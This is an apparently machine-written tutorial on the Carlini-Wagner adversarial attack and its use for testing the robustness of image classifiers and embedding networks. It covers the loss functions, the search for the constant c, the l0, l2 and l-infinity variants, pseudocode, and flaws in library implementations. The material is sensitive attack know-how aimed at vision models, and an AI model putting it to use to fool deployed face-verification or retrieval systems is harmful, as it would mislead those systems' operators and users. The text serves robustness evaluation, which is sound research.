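# Carlini-Wagner attacks as a test of the adversarial robustness of metric-learning and embedding networks

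## What are adversarial examples and embedding networks?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that makes a neural network err. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced the attack for classifiers, which are networks that choose one label from a fixed list. An embedding network instead turns each input into a point in space, and a separate rule uses the distances between points to decide, for example, whether two photographs show the same face. Researchers therefore have to adapt the attack before they can use it to test how easily an attacker could mislead an embedding network.

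### Adversarial examples and the attacker

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They produced one from every image they tried, on every network they studied. When they added random noise to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the network still got 51% of the digits right, even with noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them. Changes computed to fool the network reduced its accuracy to zero, though their standard deviation was only about a sixteenth of the noise's. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes pairs of pictures that look identical to people, but a network labels one "panda" and the other something else.

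Random testing is a poor way to find adversarial examples. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker instead searches for failures deliberately. A threat model specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge and permitted actions, and a claim that a network is robust means little without a stated threat model.

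An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong output, while a targeted attack must cause a specific wrong output chosen beforehand, such as a particular employee's name. Carlini and Wagner treat the untargeted attack as a quicker and often less accurate substitute for running a targeted attack against every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original input. Some targets are much harder to reach than others, so they report results separately for the easiest class, the hardest class and a random one.

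An attacker with white-box access knows the network's architecture and all its parameters, and can use them to compute gradients, which show how the output would respond to a small change in each pixel. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. The reason for granting white-box access is Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. A network that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, but the converse does not hold.

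The attacker's freedom to change the input needs a limit too, since an unlimited attacker could simply swap the panda for a picture of a gibbon. The usual limit is on the size of the perturbation, the change added to the input, written δ. Three norms are in common use for measuring it:

- The l0 norm counts how many values changed. For colour images Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values changed.
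- The l2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value.

For an image of four grey pixels and the perturbation (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0), the l0 norm is 2, the l2 norm is 0.5 and the l-infinity norm is 0.4. The norms differ much more on real images. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each value shifts by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, the l-infinity norm is 0.01 but the l2 norm is about 3.9.

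Carlini and Wagner concede that none of these norms matches human perception. Carlini and colleagues also acknowledge that real attackers do not keep within them. They defend using the norms by arguing that a network that fails under such tight limits will almost certainly fail under realistic ones, though passing the test does not imply that a network is safe in the real world.

One more piece of vocabulary concerns the classifier's output. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

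softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. It preserves their order, so the predicted label is the class with the largest logit. An attack succeeds once it raises a wrong class's logit above the correct class's.

### How an embedding network learns and decides

An embedding network f maps each input x to a vector f(x), called its embedding. In FaceNet, a Google face-recognition system, the vector has 128 numbers. Metric learning means training the network so that similar inputs get nearby embeddings and dissimilar inputs get distant ones. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) explain why embeddings are useful even when logits are available. An image search engine has to return the most similar pictures in a database, and a face-verification system has to handle people who were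 absent from its training data, for whom a classifier has no logits. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs, and DINOv2 are among the most widely used embedding models today. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) tests both.

Many embedding networks scale every embedding to length 1. The squared distance between two embeddings then equals 2 minus twice the cosine of the angle between them, so ranking from smallest to largest distance gives the same order as ranking from largest to smallest cosine similarity.

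Training works by lowering a loss, a number that is large when the embeddings are badly placed. The contrastive loss, which Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006), in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*, introduced, looks at two inputs at a time:

L = (1 − Y) · ½ D² + Y · ½ max(0, m − D)²

Here D is the distance between the two embeddings, Y is 0 for a similar pair and 1 for a dissimilar pair, and m is a margin. With m = 1, a similar pair at distance 0.6 has a loss of 0.18, which falls to zero only at distance zero. A dissimilar pair at distance 0.6 has a loss of 0.08, which is zero at any distance beyond 1. Hadsell and colleagues compare the effect to springs, some pulling similar points together and others pushing dissimilar points apart until they are m away from each other. Without the pushing springs, the network could bring the loss to zero by mapping every input to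 the same point.

The triplet loss looks at three inputs: a reference image a, a positive p of the same class and a negative n of another class. In the form that Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, used, it is

L = max(0, ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + α)

with a margin α of 0.2. If the squared distance to the positive is 0.5 and to the negative 0.6, the loss is 0.1; move the negative out to 0.8 and the loss is zero. The contrastive loss applies one fixed margin to every pair, however alike or unlike the classes are. The triplet loss only asks that the negative be farther away than the positive, so one person's photographs may spread out as long as strangers stay farther off still. Most triplets soon satisfy this and teach the network nothing more. Schroff and colleagues therefore searched each batch for hard ones, but found that always taking the very hardest negatives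 early in training could collapse all embeddings to a single point.

In both losses, the value for one image depends on the other images grouped with it, whereas a classifier's loss depends only on the image and its label. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning*, Panum, Wang and colleagues (2021) regard this dependence on other images as the main difficulty in training embedding networks to resist attack.

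After training, a separate rule, not the loss, turns distances into an answer. This rule also determines what counts as an error.

Under the nearest-anchor rule, the system stores a set of labelled reference inputs, called anchors, and gives a new input the label of the anchor whose embedding is closest. (Schroff and colleagues use "anchor" differently, for the reference image of a training triplet.) An attacker who perturbs the new input succeeds when an anchor of another class becomes the closest. Whether a perturbation works depends on the stored set as well as the network, so adding a single anchor can create or remove an adversarial example.

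The nearest-centroid rule replaces the individual anchors of a class by their average. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, compute for each class k the centroid

cₖ = (1 / |Sₖ|) · Σ f(xᵢ), summed over the labelled examples xᵢ in Sₖ

and assign a new input to the class with the closest centroid. To obtain probabilities they apply a softmax to the negative distances, which puts the negative distance where a classifier would have a logit. With squared Euclidean distance the resemblance is exact: the rule is algebraically the same as a linear classifier on top of the embedding. With only one example per class the centroid is that example, and the rule gives the same label as the nearest anchor. Researchers still build on it for tasks with very few labelled examples, as in *IPEC* (2026).

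A verification system accepts two photographs as the same person if the distance between their embeddings is at or below a threshold, and rejects them otherwise. FaceNet's squared distances run from 0 to 4, and a threshold of 1.1 correctly classifies every pair in one illustration by Schroff and colleagues. An attacker can cause a false accept by reducing the distance between photographs of two different people to the threshold or below, or a false reject by increasing the distance between two photographs of the same person above it.

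The standard score for the nearest-anchor rule is recall at one (R@1), the share of queries whose nearest stored neighbour belongs to the right class. If a tester submits ten photographs of birds and the nearest stored photograph shows the same species for eight of them, R@1 is 80%. If only one of the ten queries still has a correct nearest neighbour after they are perturbed, R@1 under attack is 10%. R@1 depends only on the first neighbour. Musgrave and colleagues describe a query with ten same-class references in the database, for which a network still scores 100% if it retrieves one of them first and then nine wrong pictures.

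### Two kinds of attack and the accuracy curve

An attacker can limit the perturbation and look for the worst error, or insist on an error and look for the smallest perturbation. *AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of attacks that use gradients, writes the two as different optimisation problems. A fixed-budget attack chooses a budget ε in advance and solves

maximise the model's loss on x + δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

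(up to a choice of sign for the loss). A minimum-norm attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖, subject to the model giving a wrong output on x + δ

and in both cases x + δ must remain a valid input, with every pixel between 0 and 1. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, which takes many gradient steps and returns to the allowed budget after each, is a fixed-budget attack. The Carlini-Wagner attack is a minimum-norm attack. The second problem is harder, since finding an error is only the start and the attack must then shrink the perturbation as far as it can.

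The extra work buys more information. A fixed-budget attack reports success or failure at one ε. A minimum-norm attack returns a distance for every test input, and these distances give the accuracy at all budgets together. In the notation of Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, the accuracy at budget ε is the share of test inputs whose distance d(x) exceeds it:

ρ(ε) = (1 / |D|) · Σ 1[d(x) > ε], summed over the test set D

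An input that the model gets wrong without any attack has distance 0. Suppose five test inputs have distances 0, 0.4, 0.7, 1.1 and 1.9 under model A, and 0, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 under model B.

| Budget ε | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 80% |
| 1.0 | 40% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 20% | 0% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 0% |

A tester who tried only ε = 0.5 would prefer B, and one who tried only ε = 1.0 would prefer A. The ranking of real models also changes with the budget. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 robust classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, using l2 budgets different from the one on the public leaderboard RobustBench. Seventeen of the 20 moved by at least five places. An average distance would not be enough to compare models either, because it does not show where the curve drops.

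### Upper and lower bounds

All of these curves are built from distances found by an attack. If an attack makes a network err with a perturbation of size 0.5, that proves the network is vulnerable at that distance, but a smaller perturbation might also work. Each distance is therefore an upper bound on the true minimum distance. The measured curve lies on or above the true curve, and a better attack can only lower the measured one.

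The estimated robust accuracy of a network often falls after publication, even though the network itself has not changed. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) lists several well-known robust classifiers with their originally claimed accuracy and the best estimate at the time. The figure fell from 89.6% to 88.0% for one MNIST network at an l-infinity budget of 0.3, and from 62.5% to 59.5% for one CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8/255.

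A failed attack, on the other hand, does not by itself prove whether an adversarial example exists within the budget. There may be none, or the attack may have missed one because it took too few steps or followed unhelpful gradients.

Results from Panum and colleagues show how an attack can overstate a network's robustness. They trained an embedding network with the contrastive loss on photographs of birds, and it reached an R@1 of 59.1% on unaltered images. Five-step PGD cut this to 3.9% at an l-infinity budget of 0.01, and to 8.6% at an l2 budget of 4. But each image has 150,528 values, so a perturbation that moves each value by at most 0.01 has an l2 norm of at most 3.9. If both budgets use the same pixel scale, every perturbation allowed by the l-infinity budget is also allowed by the l2 budget, and the true R@1 at the l2 budget cannot be higher than 3.9%. The measured value was 4.7 percentage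 points higher because the l2 attack missed adversarial examples that the l-infinity attack found.

A lower bound requires a proof that no perturbation below a certain size makes the network err on a given input. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples (2017)* used formal verification, which checks such statements mathematically, to find the exact minimum distance for inputs to some small MNIST networks. The Carlini-Wagner attack often found adversarial examples within 6.6% to 13% of that minimum. The same method showed that one defence, training a network on adversarial examples, increased the minimum distance by an average of 423%. Because these distances were exact, a weak attack could not explain the gain. Verification at that time could not handle larger networks, and each proof applies only to the input it was carried out for.

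## How does the Carlini-Wagner attack work?

The Carlini-Wagner attack finds adversarial examples by minimising a function with gradient descent, which repeatedly takes small steps against the function's gradient. The function adds the size of the perturbation to a measure of how far the network is from making the desired error, and a constant c sets the balance between the two.

### From a constraint to a penalty

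Szegedy and colleagues had already written down the minimum-norm problem in 2013, for an image x and a chosen target label t:

minimise ‖δ‖₂, subject to C(x + δ) = t and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

where C(x) is the label the network gives to x. Solving this exactly is hard in general, so they replaced the condition on C with a penalty:

minimise c · |δ| + loss(x + δ, t), subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The loss is typically the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to t. They solved this problem with a version of L-BFGS that keeps each variable within fixed limits, and repeated the run with different values of c. L-BFGS is an optimisation algorithm that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients. The method would give the exact answer if the loss were convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no false minima, but a neural network's loss is not convex,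 so the answer is approximate.

In this formula, c multiplies the size of the perturbation, so the largest c at which the attack still works gives the closest adversarial example. Szegedy and colleagues, however, describe searching for the smallest c.

Carlini and Wagner put the constant on the other term:

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Here f is a margin objective, a function that is zero or less exactly when the network outputs t. (Metric-learning papers use the same letter for the embedding network.) To be useful, f has to fall gradually as the image gets closer to being classified as t. The label C(x + δ) cannot replace f because it stays constant while the pixels change and then jumps, so its gradient does not show how to change the image.

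A one-pixel image shows how the two terms interact. Suppose that the pixel is black, x = 0, and that raising it by δ leaves the target's logit 1 − 2δ behind the leading one. With a squared distance, as in the l2 attack, the problem is

minimise δ² + c · max(0, 1 − 2δ)

The smallest perturbation that works is δ = 0.5, where the two logits tie, which counts as success because f is then zero. For δ below 0.5, the derivative of the objective is 2δ − 2c, so if c is below 0.5, the minimum is at δ = c. With c = 0.3, the attack fails because it ends at δ = 0.3, where the target logit is still 0.4 behind. If c is at least 0.5, the minimum is at δ = 0.5 and the attack succeeds. A larger δ would only add distance, since the penalty is already zero.

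The attack fails at c = 0.3 even though an adversarial example exists at δ = 0.5, so failure at one value of c is weak evidence that the network is robust. The required c also varies between inputs. If the target starts m logits behind and gains g logits per unit of δ, c must be at least 2m/g². Halving g in the example, from 2 to 1, raises the required c from 0.5 to 2.

### Seven candidates for the margin objective

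Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f on 1,000 random MNIST instances, using 20 values of c for each and 10,000 optimisation steps per value. In the table, F is the softmax probabilities and Z is the logits. "Best other" is the largest value among the classes other than t, and softplus(a) = log(1 + exp(a)) is a smooth version of max(a, 0). The results are for a randomly chosen target class.

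| Function | Form | Mean l2 distance | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f1 | cross-entropy for t, shifted by a constant | 4.35 | 100% |
| f2 | max(0, best other F − F of t) | 3.22 | 44% |
| f3 | softplus(best other F − F of t) − log 2 | 3.47 | 44% |
| f4 | max(0, 0.5 − F of t) | 4.03 | 55% |
| f5 | a logarithm of F of t | 3.58 | 100% |
| f6 | max(0, best other Z − Z of t) | 3.47 | 100% |
| f7 | softplus(best other Z − Z of t) − log 2 | 3.53 | 100% |

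The paper's formulas for f1 and f5 appear to contain misprints. The printed f1 has a minus sign in front of the loss, so minimising it would push the image away from the target. The printed f5 takes the logarithm of 2F − 2, which is never positive because F is a probability.

The mean distances include only successful attacks, which makes f2 look better than it is. Its mean is lower than that of f6 (3.22 versus 3.47), but f2 failed on 56% of the instances and f6 on none. For the most difficult target class, f2 succeeded 18% of the time with a mean of 2.93, while f6 succeeded every time with a mean of 6.03.

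Carlini and Wagner report a threefold difference in quality between the best and worst functions. A fair comparison of f4 and f6 shows this difference for the easiest target class, using a different method of keeping pixels valid from the one in the table. Both functions succeeded on every instance, with mean distances of 6.52 for f4 and 2.18 for f6. The paper's figures do not support its claim that cross-entropy is the worst of the seven. Cross-entropy never failed in these tests, and in the table its perturbations were 25% to 29% longer than those of f6, depending on how the target was chosen.

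Carlini and Wagner attribute the gap to the size of the gradient. They moved in a straight line from an image to its adversarial example and found that the target's logit changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9 on the first 1,000 test images of both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The target's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start and steep near the decision boundary. To leave the original image, the attack needs a c larger than 1 divided by the gradient of f there, so a tiny gradient requires a huge c. Once the image has moved and the gradient has grown, the same c makes f outweigh the distance term, and the attack moves towards misclassification regardless of the size of the perturbation.

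The effect is easy to compute for a two-class network. The table gives each function's slope, which is how much the function falls when the target class's logit rises by one.

| Function | Target 14 logits behind | Just before the tie | Target 2 logits ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f4 (probability) | 0.0000008 | 0.25 | 0 |
| f1 (cross-entropy) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| f6 (logit margin) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

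The slope of f4 grows about 300,000-fold on the way to the tie, so no single c works both at the start and at the tie. Carlini and Wagner measured a similar increase on their networks, where the average gradient rose from 2⁻²⁰ near the original image to 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, and f4 required an average c of a million. The slope of f6 stays at 1 until the attack succeeds and then drops to zero, so one value of c can balance the two terms throughout.

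Carlini and Wagner extend the argument to cross-entropy, but it explains the failures of f2, f3 and f4 better. The logarithm cancels the tiny slope of the probability, so the gradient of cross-entropy is large at the start, as the table shows. A milder mismatch remains because the slope of cross-entropy halves on the way to the tie. As a result, c has to be about twice as large as for f6, which may account for some of the extra distance.

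### Keeping every pixel valid

Each pixel value must stay between 0 and 1, a limit called a box constraint. One version of L-BFGS handles this constraint, but most gradient methods do not. Carlini and Wagner tried three ways of enforcing it.

Projection takes an ordinary gradient step and then clips any pixel value outside the range 0 to 1 to the nearest limit. This can work poorly with optimisers that carry momentum from earlier steps, because clipping changes the image without changing the momentum.

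Clipping inside the objective lets the optimised pixel values leave the valid range but clips them before they reach the network. This keeps the optimiser's state consistent, but the optimiser can get stuck. If a pixel's value has reached 1.3, the network receives 1.0, and lowering the value to 1.29 doesn't change the output. The gradient of f for that pixel is therefore zero, even if lowering the value below 1.0 would help.

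The change of variables avoids both problems. It introduces a new variable w for each pixel value and sets

x + δ = ½ (tanh(w) + 1)

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the right-hand side always lies between 0 and 1, and the optimiser can change w freely. For example, a pixel of 0.8 corresponds to w = 0.69, and raising w by 1 moves the pixel only to about 0.97.

The drawback is that pixels near black or white change slowly as w changes. The slope of a pixel value p with respect to w is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.32 at p = 0.8 but only 0.002 at p = 0.999. At exactly 0 or 1, the slope is zero and w would have to be infinite, so Carlini and Wagner stretch the range very slightly to keep w finite.

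For f6, projection and the change of variables gave nearly the same distances. With a random target, the mean distance was 3.41 for projection, 3.47 for the change of variables and 4.11 for clipping. The main advantage of the change of variables is that it works with any optimiser.

Carlini and Wagner ran the attack with Adam, an optimiser that sets each variable's step size using running averages of its gradient and squared gradient. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good adversarial examples, but Adam was much faster. It reached 95% of the optimum within 1,000 steps in 92% of cases.

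### Searching for the constant c

In the one-pixel example, every c from 0.5 upwards gives the same answer. With many pixels, a very large c makes the first steps of gradient descent follow the gradient of f almost alone, which can lead to a part of the decision boundary that is farther away than necessary.

Carlini and Wagner tested values of c from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST with f6. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1 and always succeeded when c was above 1, but with larger perturbations. They concluded that the smallest c for which the attack succeeds is usually a good choice. It gave a distance within 5% of the best c's distance in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

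The program *l2_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016) finds this value separately for each image. It starts at c = 0.001 and multiplies c by 10 until the attack succeeds. It then repeatedly halves the interval between the largest c that failed and the smallest c that succeeded. Nine rounds on the one-pixel example go as follows.

| Round | c | δ at the minimum | Target still behind by | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
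| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.998 | fails |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | fails |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | fails |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | succeeds |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0 | succeeds |
| 6 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.35 | fails |
| 7 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 | 0.125 | fails |
| 8 | 0.49375 | 0.49375 | 0.0125 | fails |
| 9 | 0.521875 | 0.5 | 0 | succeeds |

The search converges to 0.5, the smallest c that works. In this example, it finds the best perturbation in round 4, and later rounds don't improve on it because a single pixel can change in only one direction. On a real network, later rounds often find adversarial examples closer to the original input, since a smaller c gives more weight to distance from the first step.

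Even with a good c, gradient descent can settle in a local minimum, a point where every small step gives a worse result although a better solution exists elsewhere. Carlini and Wagner therefore run the attack from several random starting points near the original image, drawn from a ball whose radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. Carlini's program omits the random starts and begins each round at the original image.

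### Confidence and rounding

The final form of the margin objective adds a confidence parameter, κ:

f(x′) = max(best other Z(x′) − Z(x′) of t, −κ)

With κ = 0 this is f6, and the attack gains nothing by going beyond a tie. With κ = 5 the function keeps falling until the target logit exceeds the highest other logit by 5. In the one-pixel example, κ = 1 requires 1 − 2δ = −1, so the perturbation doubles from 0.5 to 1.

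A larger κ is useful for attacking a network that the attacker cannot inspect. An adversarial example made for one network often fools another, and Carlini and Wagner expected this to happen more often when the first network misclassifies the example with high confidence. They trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data and made adversarial examples for one of them. The share of these examples that also fooled the other network rose steadily from κ = 0 and levelled off near 100% at about κ = 20.

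κ should be zero when measuring the smallest distance, and Carlini and Wagner set it to zero when they compare distances. The same κ can also be a stricter requirement for one network than for another. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 10 changes none of its labels, but a lead of 5 between the new logits requires a lead of only 0.5 between the original ones.

The optimiser works with continuous values, but an ordinary image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The attack therefore finally rounds each value to the nearest whole number, which can make a successful attack fail. For example, the one-pixel solution of 0.5 corresponds to 127.5 out of 255. Rounding down to 127 leaves the target 0.004 logits behind, while rounding up to 128 puts it ahead.

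Rounding pixel values matters for the Carlini-Wagner attack because its changes are so small, while attacks that make large changes can usually ignore it. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and rounding can shift each by up to 1/510, for a total l2 distance of at most 0.11. The attack's mean distance on CIFAR-10 for a random target was 0.33. When rounding weakens an adversarial example, Carlini and Wagner repair it with a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time. The repair never failed in their tests, and the success rates they report are for rounded images.

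### The l2 attack in full

The l2 attack combines the squared distance, the logit margin and the change of variables:

minimise ‖½ (tanh(w) + 1) − x‖² + c · f(½ (tanh(w) + 1))

The pseudocode below follows Carlini's program, with the rounding step added from the paper.

```
input: image x with values in [0, 1], target class t, confidence κ

best ← none;  best_distance ← infinity
c ← 0.001;  low ← 0;  high ← infinity

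repeat 9 times:
    w ← artanh(0.9999995 · (2x − 1))       # begin at the original image
    reset Adam;  success ← false

    repeat 10,000 times:
        x′ ← ½ (tanh(w) + 1)
        margin ← (largest logit other than t) − (logit of t)
        distance ← ‖x′ − x‖²
        objective ← distance + c · max(margin, −κ)

        if margin ≤ −κ:
            success ← true
            if distance < best_distance:
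                best ← x′;  best_distance ← distance

        w ← Adam step that lowers the objective

    if success:  high ← c
    else:        low ← c

    if high is infinity:  c ← 10 · c
    else:                 c ← (low + high) / 2

round best to whole pixel values and repair it if necessary
return best
```

The program records the successful image closest to the original from any step of any round. A round counts as a success even if the optimiser later crosses back over the decision boundary. For an untargeted attack, the margin becomes the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit. Attacks on embedding networks use the same procedure with distances in place of logits.

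### The l0 attack

The l0 norm counts the pixels that have changed, so gradient descent cannot minimize it. A pixel that changed by 0.001 counts as much as one that changed by 0.9, and shrinking a change does not lower the norm until the change reaches zero.

Carlini and Wagner get around this by running the l2 attack repeatedly on a shrinking set of pixels. At first every pixel may change. After each successful run, they compute the gradient g of f at the adversarial example and use gᵢ · δᵢ to estimate how much the change to each pixel i contributed to the error. They restore the pixel that contributed least to its original value and exclude it from later runs. They stop when the l2 attack can no longer find an adversarial example with the remaining pixels.

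Suppose that the attack has changed four pixels.

| Pixel | Change δ | Gradient g | g · δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.30 | −2.0 | −0.60 |
| 2 | 0.02 | −5.0 | −0.10 |
| 3 | −0.40 | 1.0 | −0.40 |
| 4 | 0.10 | −0.5 | −0.05 |

The attack should remove pixel 4, which contributed least, even though pixel 2 changed less. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, choosing which pixel to remove by the size of its change alone produced perturbations with 1.5 times as many pixels. Their formula selects the pixel with the smallest gᵢ · δᵢ, which here would be pixel 1, the most useful of the four. The formula only makes sense if it refers to absolute values.

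The method is practical partly because each l2 run starts from the previous solution, which is usually close to the new one. The search for c is also simpler. It starts from a low value such as 0.0001 and doubles c until the attack succeeds or c passes a limit such as 10¹⁰. The method ends with a set of pixels from which the attack could not remove the next pixel. A smaller set may exist, because the method never brings back an excluded pixel.

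### The l-infinity attack

The l-infinity norm has a gradient almost everywhere, but it is poorly suited to gradient descent because it penalises only the largest change. If one pixel has changed by 0.50 and another by 0.49, gradient descent reduces the first change, while the term for f can increase the second. The second may then be larger at the next step, and the optimiser can alternate between them without making progress.

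Carlini and Wagner replace the norm with a penalty on every change above a threshold τ:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(0, |δᵢ| − τ)

(The paper's formula omits the absolute value around δᵢ, which would leave darkened pixels unpenalised.) With τ = 0.45, the penalty shrinks the changes to both pixels at the same time.

The threshold τ starts at 1, which permits any change. If the attack succeeds with every change below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and runs again from the last solution. The search ends when some change stays above τ. The search for c again starts with a low value and doubles it until the attack succeeds.

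If τ starts at 1 and shrinks by 10% at each step, it takes 42 steps to fall below 0.013, the mean l-infinity distance for a random target on CIFAR-10. Larger reductions would take fewer steps but give a less precise result.

Some implementations omit this correction. The l-infinity attack in Baidu's (2019) robustness library Perceptron penalises only the largest change, an approach Carlini and Wagner had tried and rejected. Its gradient also has the same sign whether a pixel has become lighter or darker, so the distance term pushes a darkened pixel further from its original value. *Source code for hyperion.torch.adv_attacks.carlini_wagner_linf* (Villalba, 2020) does include a threshold, which shrinks by a factor of 0.9. It also doubles c and allows up to 10,000 steps per run.

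### What software libraries run by default

Most researchers run the attack from a software library, whose default settings can differ greatly from those in the paper. The paper's comparison of objective functions used 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 steps per image and target. By default, Carlini's program and Foolbox both use 90,000 steps, and Foolbox also lets a run stop early.

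Several other libraries use far fewer steps. CleverHans' *attacks module* and Perceptron use 5,000, and MindArmour has the same limit in MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.carlini_wagner* (2019). ARES uses 800 and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox 100. Torchattacks uses 50 steps with c fixed at 1, and according to its documentation, it omits the search for c because of the time it takes.

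| Implementation of the l2 attack | Values of c | Steps per value | Total steps | Share of the paper's 200,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlini | 9 | 10,000 | 90,000 | 45% |
| Foolbox | 9 | 10,000 | 90,000 | 45% |
| CleverHans | 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 2.5% |
| MindSpore (MindArmour) | 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 2.5% |
| Baidu (Perceptron) | 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 2.5% |
| ARES | 4 | 200 | 800 | 0.4% |
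| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.05% |
| Torchattacks | 1 | 50 | 50 | 0.025% |

The totals are an imperfect measure of strength. In Carlini and Wagner's experiments, Adam usually came close to its optimum within 1,000 steps, so an attack limited to 1,000 steps per value of c may be only slightly weaker on similar networks. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox adds a line search, which tries several step lengths at each iteration so that each one makes more progress. But ten iterations are still very few, and according to the CleverHans documentation, short runs need a higher learning rate and produce larger perturbations.

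Anyone who shortens the attack therefore has to retune it. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) retuned the Carlini-Wagner attack to compare it with their own at 100 steps in total. On each dataset, they tried five learning rates from 0.01 to 1 and seven values of c from 0.001 to 1,000, and kept the settings that gave the smallest median distance.

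Trying too few values of c can also make the attack miss a successful perturbation. MindArmour and Perceptron start at 0.01 and multiply by 10 after each failure, so in five rounds they never try a c above 100. Dividing all the logits in the one-pixel example by 1,000 changes no label and leaves the smallest successful perturbation at 0.5, but it raises the required c from 0.5 to 500, so the attack would fail in both libraries. With Torchattacks' fixed c = 1, just halving the slope from 2 to 1 makes the attack fail, because it then needs c = 2.

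Some implementations also depart from the algorithm in ways that a list of settings does not reveal:

- MindArmour by default returns its result as soon as it has an adversarial example for every image in the batch. It does not go on to shrink the perturbations, so the distances are far from minimal.
- ARES tests whether a round succeeded by comparing the class it found with the correct label. A successful attack never matches that label, so the program treats every round as a failure and simply tries c = 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10.
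- Torchattacks gives pure black and pure white pixels an infinite w, where the slope of tanh is zero. The attack can never change those pixels, which in MNIST include most of the background.

Each of these can make a network look more robust than it is. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) reports the same problem across *AttackBench*, a benchmark of 102 attacks on nine networks. Seemingly minor differences between implementations of the same attack could dramatically change a model's apparent robustness. Many of the best-performing implementations came from the Foolbox and AdvLib libraries or the original researchers' code. Versions from CleverHans and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox did not consistently rank among the best.

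## Why is it a stronger test than gradient-sign attacks, and does it still lead?

The quickest attacks of 2016 used only the sign of the loss gradient. The Carlini-Wagner attack was slower, but it found adversarial examples that they missed, most notably in networks protected by defensive distillation. It no longer leads, because newer attacks find perturbations that are as small or smaller, usually in far fewer steps.

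### Attacks that follow the sign of the gradient

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, takes one step. For a target class t it computes

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ loss(x, t))

so every pixel value moves up or down by exactly ε, whichever lowers the loss for the target. An untargeted version moves each value in the direction that raises the loss for the correct class.

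The FGSM step would be the best possible l-infinity perturbation if the network were linear. Suppose the target class's lead grows by 2 per unit of one pixel and shrinks by 1 per unit of another. With ε = 0.1, raising the first pixel by 0.1 and lowering the second by 0.1 increases the lead by 0.3, and no other change of at most 0.1 per pixel increases it more. But real networks are nonlinear, so the step can overshoot. If raising a pixel by 0.1 produces the target class but raising it by 0.3 produces a third class, FGSM with ε = 0.3 misses the adversarial example.

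The iterative gradient sign method, by Alexey Kurakin and colleagues, takes several steps of a smaller size α and clips the total change to ε. With α = 0.05 it would find the adversarial example at 0.1 on its second step. It costs one gradient computation per step. (The formula that Carlini and Wagner print for it clips each step instead of the total change, which would not keep the image within the budget.)

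PGD generalises this procedure to other norms:

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + η · ∇L(xₖ))

Here L is the loss the attacker wants to raise, η is the step size, and P moves any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. For an l2 budget of 0.5, P shrinks the perturbation (0.6, 0.8), whose length is 1, to (0.3, 0.4). For an l-infinity budget, PGD uses the sign of the gradient, which makes it the iterative gradient sign method, often with a random starting point.

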